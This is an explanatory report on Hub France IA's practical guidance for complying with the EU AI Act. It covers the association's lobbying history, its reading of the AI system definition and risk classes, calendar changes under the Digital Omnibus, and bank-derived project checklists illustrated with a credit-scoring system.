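# Hub France IA's practical guidance for complying with the EU AI Act

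## The association, the law and the guidance it has published

Hub France IA is a French association of companies, public bodies, schools and other organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence. It was founded in 2017 and is a non-profit under a French law of 1901, according to its *Fédérer les acteurs français de l’IA* (2023). Its working groups write white papers, leaflets and checklists for professionals. Since 2024, part of this work has aimed to help organisations comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence.

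### Members and working groups

*IA, Démocratie & Souveraineté*, a Hub white paper (Cronel, Epalle and colleagues, 2026), describes the association as independent, with the role of informing and influencing debate on AI. The Hub's members include large groups, smaller firms, startups, local authorities, state services, investment funds and law firms. Rim Tehraoui is its president and Caroline Chopinaud its managing director.

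Hub France IA's own pages give different figures for its size. Its 2025 slide deck, *Uniting the national AI ecosystem*, lists more than 300 members, 50 partners, ten working groups and 20 publications. Its homepage, *Federating French AI players*, lists more than 200 member organisations, 160 startups and 50 European partners, but also more than 800 "members", without explaining who is counted. The homepage figures may be older than the deck's, since the page still features an event from December 2024. The Hub had just over 130 members at the end of 2023, so membership has more than doubled since then if the 2025 deck counts members the same way.

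CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the Hub as a partner in AI Factory France, a consortium under the national supercomputing body GENCI that includes the research institutes CNRS and Inria. The listing confirms that public bodies work with the Hub, but it is not evidence of the quality of the Hub's legal advice.

Hub France IA's homepage lists eleven working groups, on subjects including industrial maintenance, health and human resources. Lawyers and technical experts in the AI Act compass group (*Boussole de l'AI Act*, or "Boussole group") write the leaflets on the Act. Much of the method behind the leaflets comes from the Banking and Auditability working group, with experts from BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale. The homepage does not list this group, although the leaflets still link to its work.

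None of these groups has any official authority. Many of the Hub's members are firms that must obey the Act, and the association lobbied on the text while the EU was negotiating it.

### What the AI Act regulates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Clusif (2026), a French information security association, explains that none of the Act's requirements applied on that day and that they take effect in stages. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some of the dates and changed parts of the rules. The European Parliament adopted a compromise text of the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

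The Act sorts AI systems by risk. A 2026 document from the register of the Council of the EU sets out four categories, and a one-page chart of August 2026 from the French data protection authority, CNIL's *Règlement IA*, supplies examples:

- Unacceptable risk: Article 5 bans these practices. They include social scoring and the exploitation of people's vulnerability.
- High risk: the law allows these systems under strict requirements. Article 6 defines the category through two annexes. Annex I concerns products that other EU laws already regulate; Annex III covers eight areas and names specific uses in each. Systems for recruitment are an example.
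- Transparency risk: chatbots and generators of artificial content fall here, and people must receive certain information about them.
- Minimal risk: this is everything else. By the reading in the Hub's first definitions leaflet, Hub France IA's *AI Act* (2024), such systems carry no obligations.

A system's purpose decides whether it is high-risk, a point that the French banking and insurance supervisor stressed to the financial sector in July 2026 (ACPR, 2026). The technique matters much less. A chatbot that uses scripted questions to help visitors find their way around a website is not high-risk, but a similar chatbot that collects a consumer's details for a credit decision is part of a high-risk use. The second chatbot is also still subject to transparency duties, because the categories can overlap. Hub France IA's *AI Act : différents scénarii de classification* (2025) works through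 eight combinations.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately from its four risk levels. Such a model can do many distinct tasks and serve as a component of many systems. GPT, Llama and Mistral are examples, whereas ChatGPT is a system because it adds an interface and other components to a model. Hub France IA (2024), in a second definitions leaflet, lists the main duties of a model's provider: to keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law, publish information on the training data, and explain the model's capabilities and limits to firms that build on it. The provider has these duties because nobody further down the chain has the information. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

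A company therefore has to know its role as well as its system. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in its professional activity. Hub France IA's *Objectifs métier* (2025) illustrates the division with a speech-to-text tool. The provider defines the tool's purpose, transcribing professional meetings, and must also anticipate foreseeable misuse. One deployer uses it for the minutes of internal meetings, while a journalist uses it for interviews. For systems with only transparency risk, Clusif's table of duties puts the same heading, information and transparency, under both roles. For high-risk systems the two roles' duties differ, and a company that mistakes its role can create a good deal of work for itself.

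The Act also distinguishes between the requirements a high-risk system must meet and the obligations its operators must fulfil, and Article 1(2) lists both. Hub France IA's *Gouvernance des données* (2025) keeps the two apart when it deals with data. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system to be relevant, representative and checked for bias. Article 17 obliges the provider to run a quality management system, including written procedures for acquiring, labelling and storing data. A provider with excellent data would still breach Article 17 if it had no written procedures. An inspector could check compliance with Article 10 by examining the data sets, but would have to examine the company to check compliance with Article 17.

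### From lobbying to guidance

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. In July, the banking group replied to the Commission's consultation with Hub France IA's twelve-page *Questions sur la proposition de la Commission européenne* (2021). The bankers accepted that AI needed regulation and considered their institutions ready for it, since existing audits already covered some of the proposed measures. They objected to the proposal's breadth and cost. They considered many of the requirements for high-risk systems impossible to meet in practice and would have preferred principles to detailed rules.

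Their first recommendation was to restrict the definition of AI to machine learning, the first of three families of techniques in the draft's Annex I. Banks had long used software built on hand-written rules or classical statistics, which the draft would have brought under the new law. Legislators instead dropped the list of techniques, and according to the Hub's 2024 reading, the final definition covers linear and logistic regression, decision trees and systems based on logic or stored knowledge.

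The group also wanted to split the high-risk category into a very short list of uses under the full rules and a longer list under principles of good practice that firms could apply in their own way. It was worried about cost. The Commission had estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. The banks thought this covered little more than the certificate, and estimated that implementation would cost €60,000 to €100,000. They gave no calculation for that range, so it is an informed guess by interested parties.

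The bankers' most technical request concerned "substantial modification", a change after release that requires a new conformity assessment. A machine-learning model loses accuracy as the data it processes in use diverge from its training data, and it is usually retrained to correct this. If every retraining counted as a substantial modification, regular retraining would become impossible. For systems that keep learning after release, the draft already exempted changes that the provider had described in advance. The bankers replied that providers would then have to describe possible changes very broadly, and asked how a certifying body would judge the limits. The definition in the adopted Act covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. This is much closer to what the banks needed, although nothing in the documents shows that their reply caused the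 change.

In February 2023 Hub France IA's group on the draft regulation, with contributors from La Poste, the railway company SNCF and several smaller firms, published a milder response, this time to the negotiating position that the Council had adopted in December 2022. In the eight-page *Position paper sur l’orientation générale de la proposition de règlement* (2023), the group welcomed the new wording on substantial modification and other concessions to providers. It still objected to the word "autonomy" in the definition of an AI system, which in its view confused systems that analyse with systems that decide. It asked for a standard or official guidance to clarify the word, which stayed in the final text.

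The Hub also objected to the draft's references to validation "by tests" and to "probabilistic thresholds", which it considered narrower than normal practice. It wanted the law to require "validation" and leave the methods to harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity to those who follow them. The Hub also argued that the full high-risk requirements would suit developers of general-purpose AI poorly, because several parties often build a pre-trained model together and cannot foresee all its uses. The final Act partly addresses this concern with separate rules for these models.

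The Hub's turn towards practical help shows in its December 2023 presentation, which lists the year's lobbying, including approaches to the EU institutions and the French president's office, and then announces a "survival guide" for implementing the AI Act, planned for 2024. The same people worked on both the lobbying and the guidance. Françoise Soulié-Fogelman, the Hub's scientific adviser, and Bertrand Cassar of La Poste are among the contacts listed in the 2023 position paper, and they later signed the editorial of the Hub's guide to trustworthy AI. They knew the Act from years of following it, but they had also spent those years arguing for lighter duties, which is relevant wherever a leaflet settles an open question in favour of companies.

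### The guidance and its foundations

The series began with two publications in July 2024. Hub France IA's *AI Act* (2024), by the Boussole group, puts the timetable and the Hub's recommended steps on a single slide. Hub France IA's *Opérationnaliser la gestion des risques des systèmes d’Intelligence Artificielle*, a 68-page white paper by the banking group, follows an AI project from the first idea to monitoring and builds on a white paper of October 2022. The banking group warned that the Act had only just appeared and that it would need in-depth study before the group could match its tools to the requirements. The group left that work to a later guide.

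Hub France IA has since done much of this matching in its leaflets. Six of them each cover a project phase from the bankers' white paper and link its steps to articles of the Act. *Définition d’un projet* (2025) covers the choice of projects, and the next two leaflets cover business objectives and data governance. *Modélisation* (2025) covers building and testing a model, *Production* covers running it, and *Transfert au métier* covers handing it over to its users. The ten leaflets in the table below total 32 slides. All the dated leaflets predate the Digital Omnibus.

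The Hub has also published a broader guide, *Premiers pas vers l'IA de Confiance*, with the consulting firm Wavestone, and marketed an online course on the Act with a brochure (Hub France IA, 2024). In June 2025 the Boussole group held a webinar on what the Act means for maintenance software, with speakers from Orange and SNCF Voyageurs (Hub France IA's newsletter *IA frugale*, 2025).

| Date | Document | Written by | Length | Purpose |
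|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | White paper on controlling AI risks | Banking group | – | Describe how banks build AI and analyse the risks |
| July 2024 | White paper on putting risk management into practice | Banking group | 68 pages | Propose tools for each step of a project |
| July 2024 | Key dates | Boussole group | 1 slide | Timetable and recommended steps |
| September and October 2024 | Definitions, first and second leaflet | Boussole group | 4 slides each | Explain legal terms |
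| March 2025 | Project definition; business objectives | Boussole group | 4 slides each | Select a project and specify its aims |
| April 2025 | Data governance | Boussole group | 4 slides | Checklist for collecting and preparing data |
| June 2025 | Classification | Boussole group | 3 slides | Examples of how categories combine |
| July 2025 | Modelling | Boussole group | 4 slides | Checklists for high-risk systems and general-purpose models |
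| No date | Production; handover to users | Boussole group | 2 slides each | Deployment, monitoring, training of users |
| 2025 | Guide to trustworthy AI | Trustworthy-AI group, with Wavestone | 50 pages | First steps in governance for large organisations |
| November 2024 (brochure) | Online course on the AI Act | Hub France IA | 30 lessons | Training for managers and developers |

This material draws on three kinds of source, and a single leaflet may combine two of them. The first is the Hub's reading of the legal text, which can show how a group of lawyers and engineers understood the Act at the time of writing, and which anyone can check against the articles they cite. The second is the working practice of the three banks. It can show that a way of organising AI projects works in large firms with long experience of audits, but not that the Act requires it or that a firm of twenty people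 could manage it. The third consists of surveys, product reviews and records of use, including a survey on the Act's expected impact that the Hub and its European partners published in December 2022. These can show what participating firms expected, reported or did.

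## Reading the law: definitions, risk classes and deadlines

The Hub interprets the Act mostly in four documents: the one-slide calendar, the banking group's 2024 white paper, the first definitions leaflet and the classification leaflet. A company that follows them works out whether its software is an AI system, then which duties apply, and then when they start.

The European Commission's guidelines on the Act, like these documents, are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the law authoritatively. But national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading, so a company that follows a leaflet instead should be ready to justify its choice.

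### What counts as an AI system

Article 3(1) defines an AI system by its ability to infer from inputs how to generate outputs. Hub France IA's definitions leaflet derives two conditions from recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The system must generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment, and it must be able to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data. On this reading, the definition covers every system whose behaviour results from learning on an initial data set. That includes linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs, and logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome such as a loan default. The Hub also includes symbolic AI, meaning systems that reason from facts and rules that experts have encoded.

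The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. The guidelines divide the definition into seven elements, including the "autonomy" that the Hub had wanted clarified in 2023. A system counts as autonomous if it can produce an output that no human has manually controlled or exactly specified, even when a person has to enter the inputs. The definition does not require the ability to keep learning after release.

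The Commission largely agrees with the Hub about symbolic AI. It counts expert systems as AI, giving the example of early medical diagnosis programs that drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge encoded from doctors. The Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has since supported this reading in the law itself. It adds an Annex XIV with a code for AI systems based on symbolic AI and expert systems. The annex only defines which systems a certifying body may assess, but the code would have no use if symbolic systems fell outside the Act.

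The Hub's wording is still too broad for a company with a lot of ordinary software. The Commission's guidelines exclude programs that only execute rules written by people, such as a database filter or a standard spreadsheet, and even a chess program that evaluates positions with fixed heuristics. But the boundary is not very firm, because the guidelines also mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ from the medical systems the Commission counts as AI.

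It is harder to tell whether regression counts as an AI system. Paragraph 42 of the guidelines excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and it treats many years of established use as one sign of this. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties disagreed in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, arguing that the exclusion applies only where regression serves mathematical optimisation. On that reading, a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults would remain an AI system.

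The rest of the guidelines partly supports the second view. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning from examples paired with the correct answer, which is also how a bank fits a regression to past loans. It excludes "simple prediction systems", but its examples are much cruder than a credit score. One always predicts a share's historical average price, and another forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

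Financial supervisors consider the matter unsettled. ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l’IA dans le secteur financier* (2026) calls paragraph 42 ambiguous and reports uncertainty for everyone concerned. The European Central Bank and the EU's banking and insurance authorities tried and failed to have the Act changed through the Omnibus, then sought a change to Annex III through the consultation on high-risk systems.

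The Hub's broad reading therefore remains open to challenge, but it is the safer one for companies. It also goes against the interests of the banks, which had asked for a narrower definition in 2021. Wrongly counting software as AI would usually only add an unnecessary line to an inventory, because the Act places no requirements on the vast majority of AI systems. The definition matters much more to a bank that scores consumers by logistic regression, because its system is high-risk if the Hub is right but isn't an AI system at all if regression is excluded.

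### When a change requires a new assessment

The definitions leaflet also covers substantial modification, the banks' main technical concern in 2021. Hub France IA distinguishes changes to a system's design, such as a new architecture or an unplanned recalibration, from changes to its use, such as applying it to a different task. In its interpretation, recalibrating a model after its performance declines is not a substantial modification if the developers anticipated it and defined the corrective measures in their monitoring process.

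Suppose a bank's monitoring plan provides for refitting a credit model on recent data whenever its accuracy falls below a set level. On the Hub's reading, the bank can refit the model without a new assessment. The bank would probably need one if it made an unplanned change, such as replacing the model's decision tree with a neural network.

The reading fits Article 3(23), but the Hub's explanation differs from the article in two ways. Its summary treats every unplanned change as substantial, whereas the article also requires the change to affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. The Hub also refers to changes anticipated during development, while the article refers to changes planned in the provider's initial conformity assessment, so a note in a developer's file would not be enough. The provider should describe the planned recalibration in the technical documentation, as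 the leaflet's reference to Annex IV implies, and in the instructions for use, where the white paper's summary of Article 13 also places such changes.

The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system do not cover substantial modifications. CNIL's presentation at ACPR's July 2026 meeting lists separate guidelines on them, which a company should consult before relying on the Hub. The Hub left open whether fine-tuning a general-purpose model counts as one.

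A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. Since the leaflet appeared, the European Union has made this easier to manage by requiring the original provider to give the new one sufficient technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

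### Eight combinations of three labels

The classification leaflet has three yes-or-no questions about a system: is it high-risk, does it contain a general-purpose AI model, and do special transparency duties apply? The answers are independent, so there are eight possible cases. Hub France IA gives an example of each but leaves out banned systems, which no company may use whatever the answers. The labels below follow its descriptions.

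| Example | High-risk | General-purpose model | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music or book recommendations | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with predefined questions that helps visitors navigate a website | No | No | Yes |
| Translation or speech transcription with a large language model | No | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT | No | Yes | Yes |
| Credit decisions for individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Credit decisions by a decision tree, with a chatbot that collects the consumer's details | Yes | No | Yes |
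| Suggestions of existing training content, based on a person's needs and learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sorting and selecting CVs for job interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "high-risk" and "transparency" labels determine duties for the system itself. For a firm that builds on someone else's model, the "general-purpose" label is mostly a reminder to get the model's documentation.

The transcription tool contains a general-purpose model, and producing a transcript is not in itself a high-risk use. The Hub exempts the tool from the transparency label because its output is faithful to the input or because a human reviews it, but these two reasons do not have the same legal weight. Article 50(2) exempts a provider from marking artificial content if the system does not substantially alter the input or its meaning, which fits a faithful transcript. Human review belongs to a different exception,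 for deployers who publish text on matters of public interest, and it counts only if someone holds editorial responsibility for the publication. The provider of a tool that freely rewrites what people said could therefore not avoid the marking duty just because an employee reads the result.

The CV tool has all three labels. It runs on a general-purpose model, and the Hub describes systems of this type as generating content or interacting with a user. Its high-risk label is the most certain, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as an example. A vendor would probably fail to avoid this label by arguing that the tool only prepares a recruiter's decision about whom to interview. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that do not pose a significant risk, including those that only prepare a human assessment, but it never exempts profiling, the automated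 evaluation of personal characteristics. A tool that selects candidates from their CVs is profiling them. According to ACPR's account of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on the classification.

The website chatbot is a weaker example. If it only follows a script written by a person, the Commission's guidelines suggest that it is not an AI system, and the Act's transparency duties would not apply. It belongs in the table if a trained component interprets the visitor's questions. The credit chatbot is part of a high-risk system either way, provided the bank trained the decision tree on data, because the tree's output determines who receives credit.

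### The white paper's risk table

The banking group's white paper has a more serious problem in a table of risk categories. The table lists the characteristics of a high-risk system and joins several of them with "and". One is that the system must undergo a fundamental-rights impact assessment, a study of how its use could affect people's rights. Read literally, the table makes this assessment a condition for being high-risk.

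Under the AI Act, classification comes before the assessment of fundamental rights. Article 6 sets out two routes by which a system becomes high-risk. Either it has a use listed in Annex III, or it is a regulated product or the safety component of one, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also start from these two routes. If a system is high-risk, Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess its effect on fundamental rights. They include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess consumers' credit or to price life and health insurance.

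Article 27 does not require an ordinary private employer with a CV-sorting tool to carry out an impact assessment. If the employer took the table literally, it could wrongly conclude that its tool was not high-risk. The white paper corrects the mistake one page later, where it describes the two routes without mentioning the impact assessment. The table also places the product laws in "Annex II", as earlier drafts did, but the final Act lists them in Annex I. The group wrote before the Act's official publication and probably combined notes from several versions.

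The Omnibus has since narrowed the product route. An AI system that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or another purpose unrelated to safety is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Machinery has moved to the part of Annex I where sector-specific law applies instead of most of the Act. A company that claims the Article 6(3) exemption for an Annex III system must still document its reasons and register the system in the EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing the registration requirement, but legislators kept a simpler version of it.

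### Credit scoring, pricing and fraud detection

The Hub uses credit decisions as an example, but a bank has many related systems to classify, and official guidance has since clarified how to classify several of them. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and ACPR presented their consequences for banks and insurers on 1 July.

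According to ACPR, every AI system that assesses a person's creditworthiness for access to essential services is high-risk, which confirms the Hub's example. A system used exclusively for pricing, such as setting the interest rate on a loan, is not high-risk, nor is one whose primary purpose is to detect fraud. A model that sets the rate and also helps decide whether to grant the loan would not qualify for the pricing exception.

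The rule for insurance is different because Annex III expressly includes both risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. An insurer's system that mainly detects fraud is also high-risk if it assesses risks or sets prices. A financial group could therefore have similar pricing models in different risk classes at its bank and its life insurer.

These answers do not all have the same authority. Annex III itself excludes fraud detection from the credit category, whereas the exclusion for loan pricing comes from draft guidelines. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The French parliament had also yet to approve ACPR's role as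 supervisor under the Act when ACPR gave its view.

### The Hub's calendar and the dates now in force

The July 2024 slide combines a timeline with a sequence of steps. Hub France IA recommends that a company first appoint a pool of experts and set up its governance. The company should then inventory its AI systems and, separately, its general-purpose models, determine the risk level of each entry and its own role, and list the resulting obligations. After that, it should carry out the compliance work and document it. In parallel, it should withdraw or change any banned systems and train its staff.

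The steps come in this order because duties under the Act depend on role and risk level. Early errors also carry through to later steps. For example, a bank that leaves its logistic regressions out of the inventory will not check whether any of them scores consumers.

The order of work still holds, but several of the dates are no longer correct. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication. The table compares the Hub's slide with the amended Act and, for the standards, with Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service.

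| Subject | Hub calendar, July 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 2 August 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Same date for the original bans; 2 December 2026 for those added by the Omnibus |
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models already on the market by then | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | No separate entry | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generators already on the market |
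| High-risk systems in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| National regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Harmonised standards | Second half of 2025 | One published in October 2026, the rest in development |

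The European standards bodies missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025, and legislators gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The standard Marcelin reports for October 2026 covers quality management systems. Providers still have no harmonised standards for the other subjects on the Hub's slide, such as data governance and human oversight.

One system can have several deadlines. For the CV tool, the model provider's duties have applied since August 2025 if the model was new then, the transparency duties have applied since August 2026, and the high-risk requirements start in December 2027. A provider that puts an Annex III system on the market before December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2030.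 The Hub's slide includes the exemption, but with the old cut-off of August 2026.

The duty on AI literacy, the knowledge that staff need to use AI competently, is now lighter. In its slide, the Hub tells companies to guarantee a sufficient level. The new Article 4 requires them to take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee a specific level for any individual. Companies must still act, so the Hub's advice to train staff remains sound.

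Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks adequate safeguards, so providers of general image generators have to check their products too. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to produce such material.

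The Hub does not appear to have issued a revised calendar. A company that still follows the original would prepare its Annex III systems sixteen months early, which is legal but means spending the money sooner than necessary. The original calendar also omits the new bans, which already apply.

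## Bank practice turned into checklists for AI projects

The method behind the six project leaflets comes from two white papers by the banking group: a 2022 catalogue of AI risks and a 2024 set of tools for controlling them.

### The banks' risks and tools

For Hub France IA's *Contrôle des risques des systèmes d’Intelligence Artificielle* (2022), each of the three banks drew up its own inventory of risks, from the business idea to daily use. Each bank noted who would suffer from each risk, what damage could follow and which controls it could apply. The banks then compared inventories, removed duplicates and concentrated on risks that AI creates or increases. The merged list contained 35 risks, according to Hub France IA's slides from May 2023, *Contrôle des risques des systèmes d’IA* (2023).

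Each bank ranked the risks from 1 to 10, and the group discussed the rankings until it had a common top ten. It published them in the order of a project, not in order of importance:

- AI that does not suit the business need
- protected or sensitive data in training
- bias that nobody identifies, or that the model creates or amplifies
- misunderstanding of the data
- continuous automatic retraining
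- results that people cannot interpret or explain
- deployment without enough standardisation, security and checks
- no performance indicators, or no monitoring
- poor handover to the business users
- unclear roles and responsibilities

Several of these risks have little to do with algorithms. In one of the group's examples, data scientists train a model to predict a variable named "Défaut", unaware that the real record of defaults has another name. A data dictionary and a meeting with the people who know the data would prevent the mistake.

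The group's list leaves out overfitting (when a model memorises its training data and fails on new cases) and poor documentation in general, because banks have long experience of building models. The group warned that these problems need attention when outside suppliers or inexperienced teams do the work. A small firm building its first model might therefore need a different top ten.

The controls also assume an organisation specific to finance, with three "lines of defence". The people responsible for a model's use check it first, an independent team reviews it, and internal audit examines the work of both. Staff from all three lines contributed to the white paper, so it is good evidence of how large, supervised banks organise this work, but weaker evidence that the method prevents harm, because the group gave no figures on incidents or costs. The bankers also acknowledged that even banks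 had not yet industrialised most of their work on detecting and reducing AI risks.

In its July 2024 white paper, Hub France IA matches about forty tools to the steps of an AI project. The tools include procedures, templates, spreadsheets, scores and software, and each should help with the step and leave proof for an auditor. For example, the owner of a data set fills in a form stating who may use the data and for how long. A standard template for model documentation lets an independent reviewer follow the data scientist's choices.

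The group had worked from successive drafts of the law and done no legal analysis, so the leaflets had to link the tools to the Act's articles.

### One credit-scoring system, phase by phase

Suppose a bank builds a model that estimates whether consumers will repay a loan, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank is both provider and deployer, and its system is high-risk because it assesses individuals' creditworthiness. The table shows the main records the bank would keep if it followed the six project leaflets.

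| Phase | Evidence to keep | Use of the project sheet | Articles served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project definition | Decision log, triage result, first risk register, proof of staff training | Record the reason for using AI, the expected risk level and the bank's role | 4, 5, 6, 9 |
| Business objectives | Scoping note, estimate of value, launch decision, chosen metrics | Record the purpose and the data needed; confirm the risk level | 3(12), 72 |
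| Data governance | Origin, content and preparation of each data set; written data procedures | Consult the risk level and role | 10, 11, 13, 17 |
| Modelling | Test protocol and results, plan for logs, process for human oversight, instructions for use | Record the choice of model | 9, 11 to 15, 17 |
| Production | Automatic logs, monitoring protocol, audit reports | None listed | 12, 14, 72 |
| Handover to users | Proof of user training, updated instructions, information notices | Update the business and technical metrics | 13, 50 |

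The bank opens the project sheet when someone proposes the idea, and teams in later phases consult it to see which requirements apply. If the project changes, the bank redefines its objectives and decides again whether to continue. Hub France IA says in the project-definition leaflet that the Act does not require the sheet and that the sheet cannot replace the technical documentation.

Some of the sheet's legal references are imprecise. The Hub cites Article 72 for the company's role, although that article concerns monitoring after release. It also cites recital 165, which concerns voluntary codes of conduct, for the justification of using AI. Asking whether a project needs AI is sensible management, but a bank would not breach the Act merely by failing to record the answer.

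**Project definition.** Business staff and AI experts collect ideas, select those that fit the company's strategy and exclude any banned practice. They then roughly assess the risks, for which the 2024 white paper suggests a triage score inspired by SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk. The company scores each project from 0 to 1 on its impact, its complexity and how easily staff can monitor its performance. It has to reverse the monitoring score before combining the three, because a system that is easy to monitor is less risky.

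The following example uses invented numbers.

| Project | Impact | Complexity | Ease of monitoring | Monitoring score, reversed | Simple average | Average with impact counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-credit scoring | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Assistant that searches internal documents | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The document assistant is the riskier project under a simple average of the scores, but credit scoring is riskier if impact counts twice. Hub France IA gives no rule for combining the scores and no threshold for action, so the ranking depends on the method each company chooses. This is consistent with the banking group's position in 2022, when it deliberately offered no universal scoring grid because a risk's impact depends on the model and its context.

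The score can help a bank decide how closely to review a project, but it cannot change the legal class. The credit system would remain high-risk even with a score of 0.1. In the project-definition leaflet, the company assesses the risk level under both the Act and its own policies, which avoids confusing the two.

**Business objectives.** The bank writes a scoping note on the expected benefits, the available data and its ability to deploy the system. If it goes ahead, it chooses metrics for the business, such as application processing time, and for the model, such as accuracy. It also defines the intended purpose. In the business-objectives leaflet, Hub France IA treats any change of intended purpose as a new product with its own compliance work. If the bank later wanted to use its credit model to price life insurance, it would have to start again from the classification.

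**Data governance.** The bank collects the data, checks them against the quality criteria of Article 10, documents them and prepares them for training. The banking group noted in 2022 that credit data show whether past borrowers repaid, but not whether rejected applicants would have. A model that learns only from accepted loans may therefore misjudge applicants who resemble those the bank used to reject. Retention rules can also limit the data available, for example when a model needs ten years of history and the bank keeps only three.

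Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. In its data-governance leaflet, Hub France IA goes further and wants the same quality for the data that the system processes in use. Article 26 already requires part of this, since deployers must ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

**Modelling.** The team compares several models with the bank's existing process, simple rules or human performance. It agrees on a test protocol with the other people involved and repeats the tests until a model meets the requirements. Business experts should check whether the most influential variables make sense. The team also starts to design the logs, human oversight and instructions for deployers, because these would be difficult to add after release.

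Banks still need judgement when they test a model for bias. One method in the 2022 white paper divides the acceptance rate of a protected group by that of a favoured group. If a model accepted 45% of women and 60% of men (invented figures), the ratio would be 0.75, below the common threshold of 0.8. But Hub France IA points out that this threshold has no regulatory force for AI models outside the United States. Another method compares acceptance rates only among applicants who would repay. A model may pass one test and fail the other, so the bank has to choose a measure and explain its choice.

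The law on the data for such tests has changed since the leaflets appeared. The Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary. The reason, according to Recital 9 of the text in the Conseil de l'Union européenne's *Résultat de la première lecture du Parlement européen* (2026), is that deployers can also cause bias.

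**Production.** The bank deploys the system and monitors its inputs, results and security. It should decide beforehand who calculates each metric, which values trigger an alert and who may order retraining. Defaults take months or years to appear, so the bank also needs earlier warning signs. It can check whether new applicants differ from those in the training data, and how often loan officers overrule the model. The 2024 white paper gives retention periods of at least six months for the logs and ten years for the documentation.

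The production leaflet appears to swap two references. Hub France IA cites Article 20 for reporting incidents to the authorities and Article 73 for corrective measures. Article 20 mainly requires providers to correct or withdraw systems that do not comply, while Article 73 covers the reporting of serious incidents. The banks' white paper cites both correctly. Article 20 does also require providers to inform the authorities of certain risks, but a compliance officer who read only that article would miss the reporting deadlines in Article 73, which are 15 days in most cases and shorter in the most serious ones.

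**Handover to users.** The bank trains its loan officers in the system's uses and limits and gives them a user guide, which Hub France IA labels as good practice. It then regularly checks whether the system still meets the business need. If the technical metrics look good but the business results do not, the team returns to modelling.

### What the checklists leave out

A bank that completed all six checklists would still not be ready to use its credit system. The checklists omit the conformity assessment, the EU declaration of conformity, the CE marking and the registration in the EU database, although the 2024 white paper lists all four. The bank would also have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights under Article 27.

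The handover leaflet omits a right to information that loan applicants have. The Hub cites only Article 50, which would apply if, for example, the bank used a chatbot. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make a decision about them. The bank must therefore tell applicants about its scoring model even if they deal only with a human adviser.

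The banks' method divides responsibility for each model into six roles, including owner, developer, validator and monitor. Three large banks can staff these roles, but a firm of twenty people would struggle to have different people build and review a model. The firm could ask an outside expert to do the review, and it could combine several documents into one.

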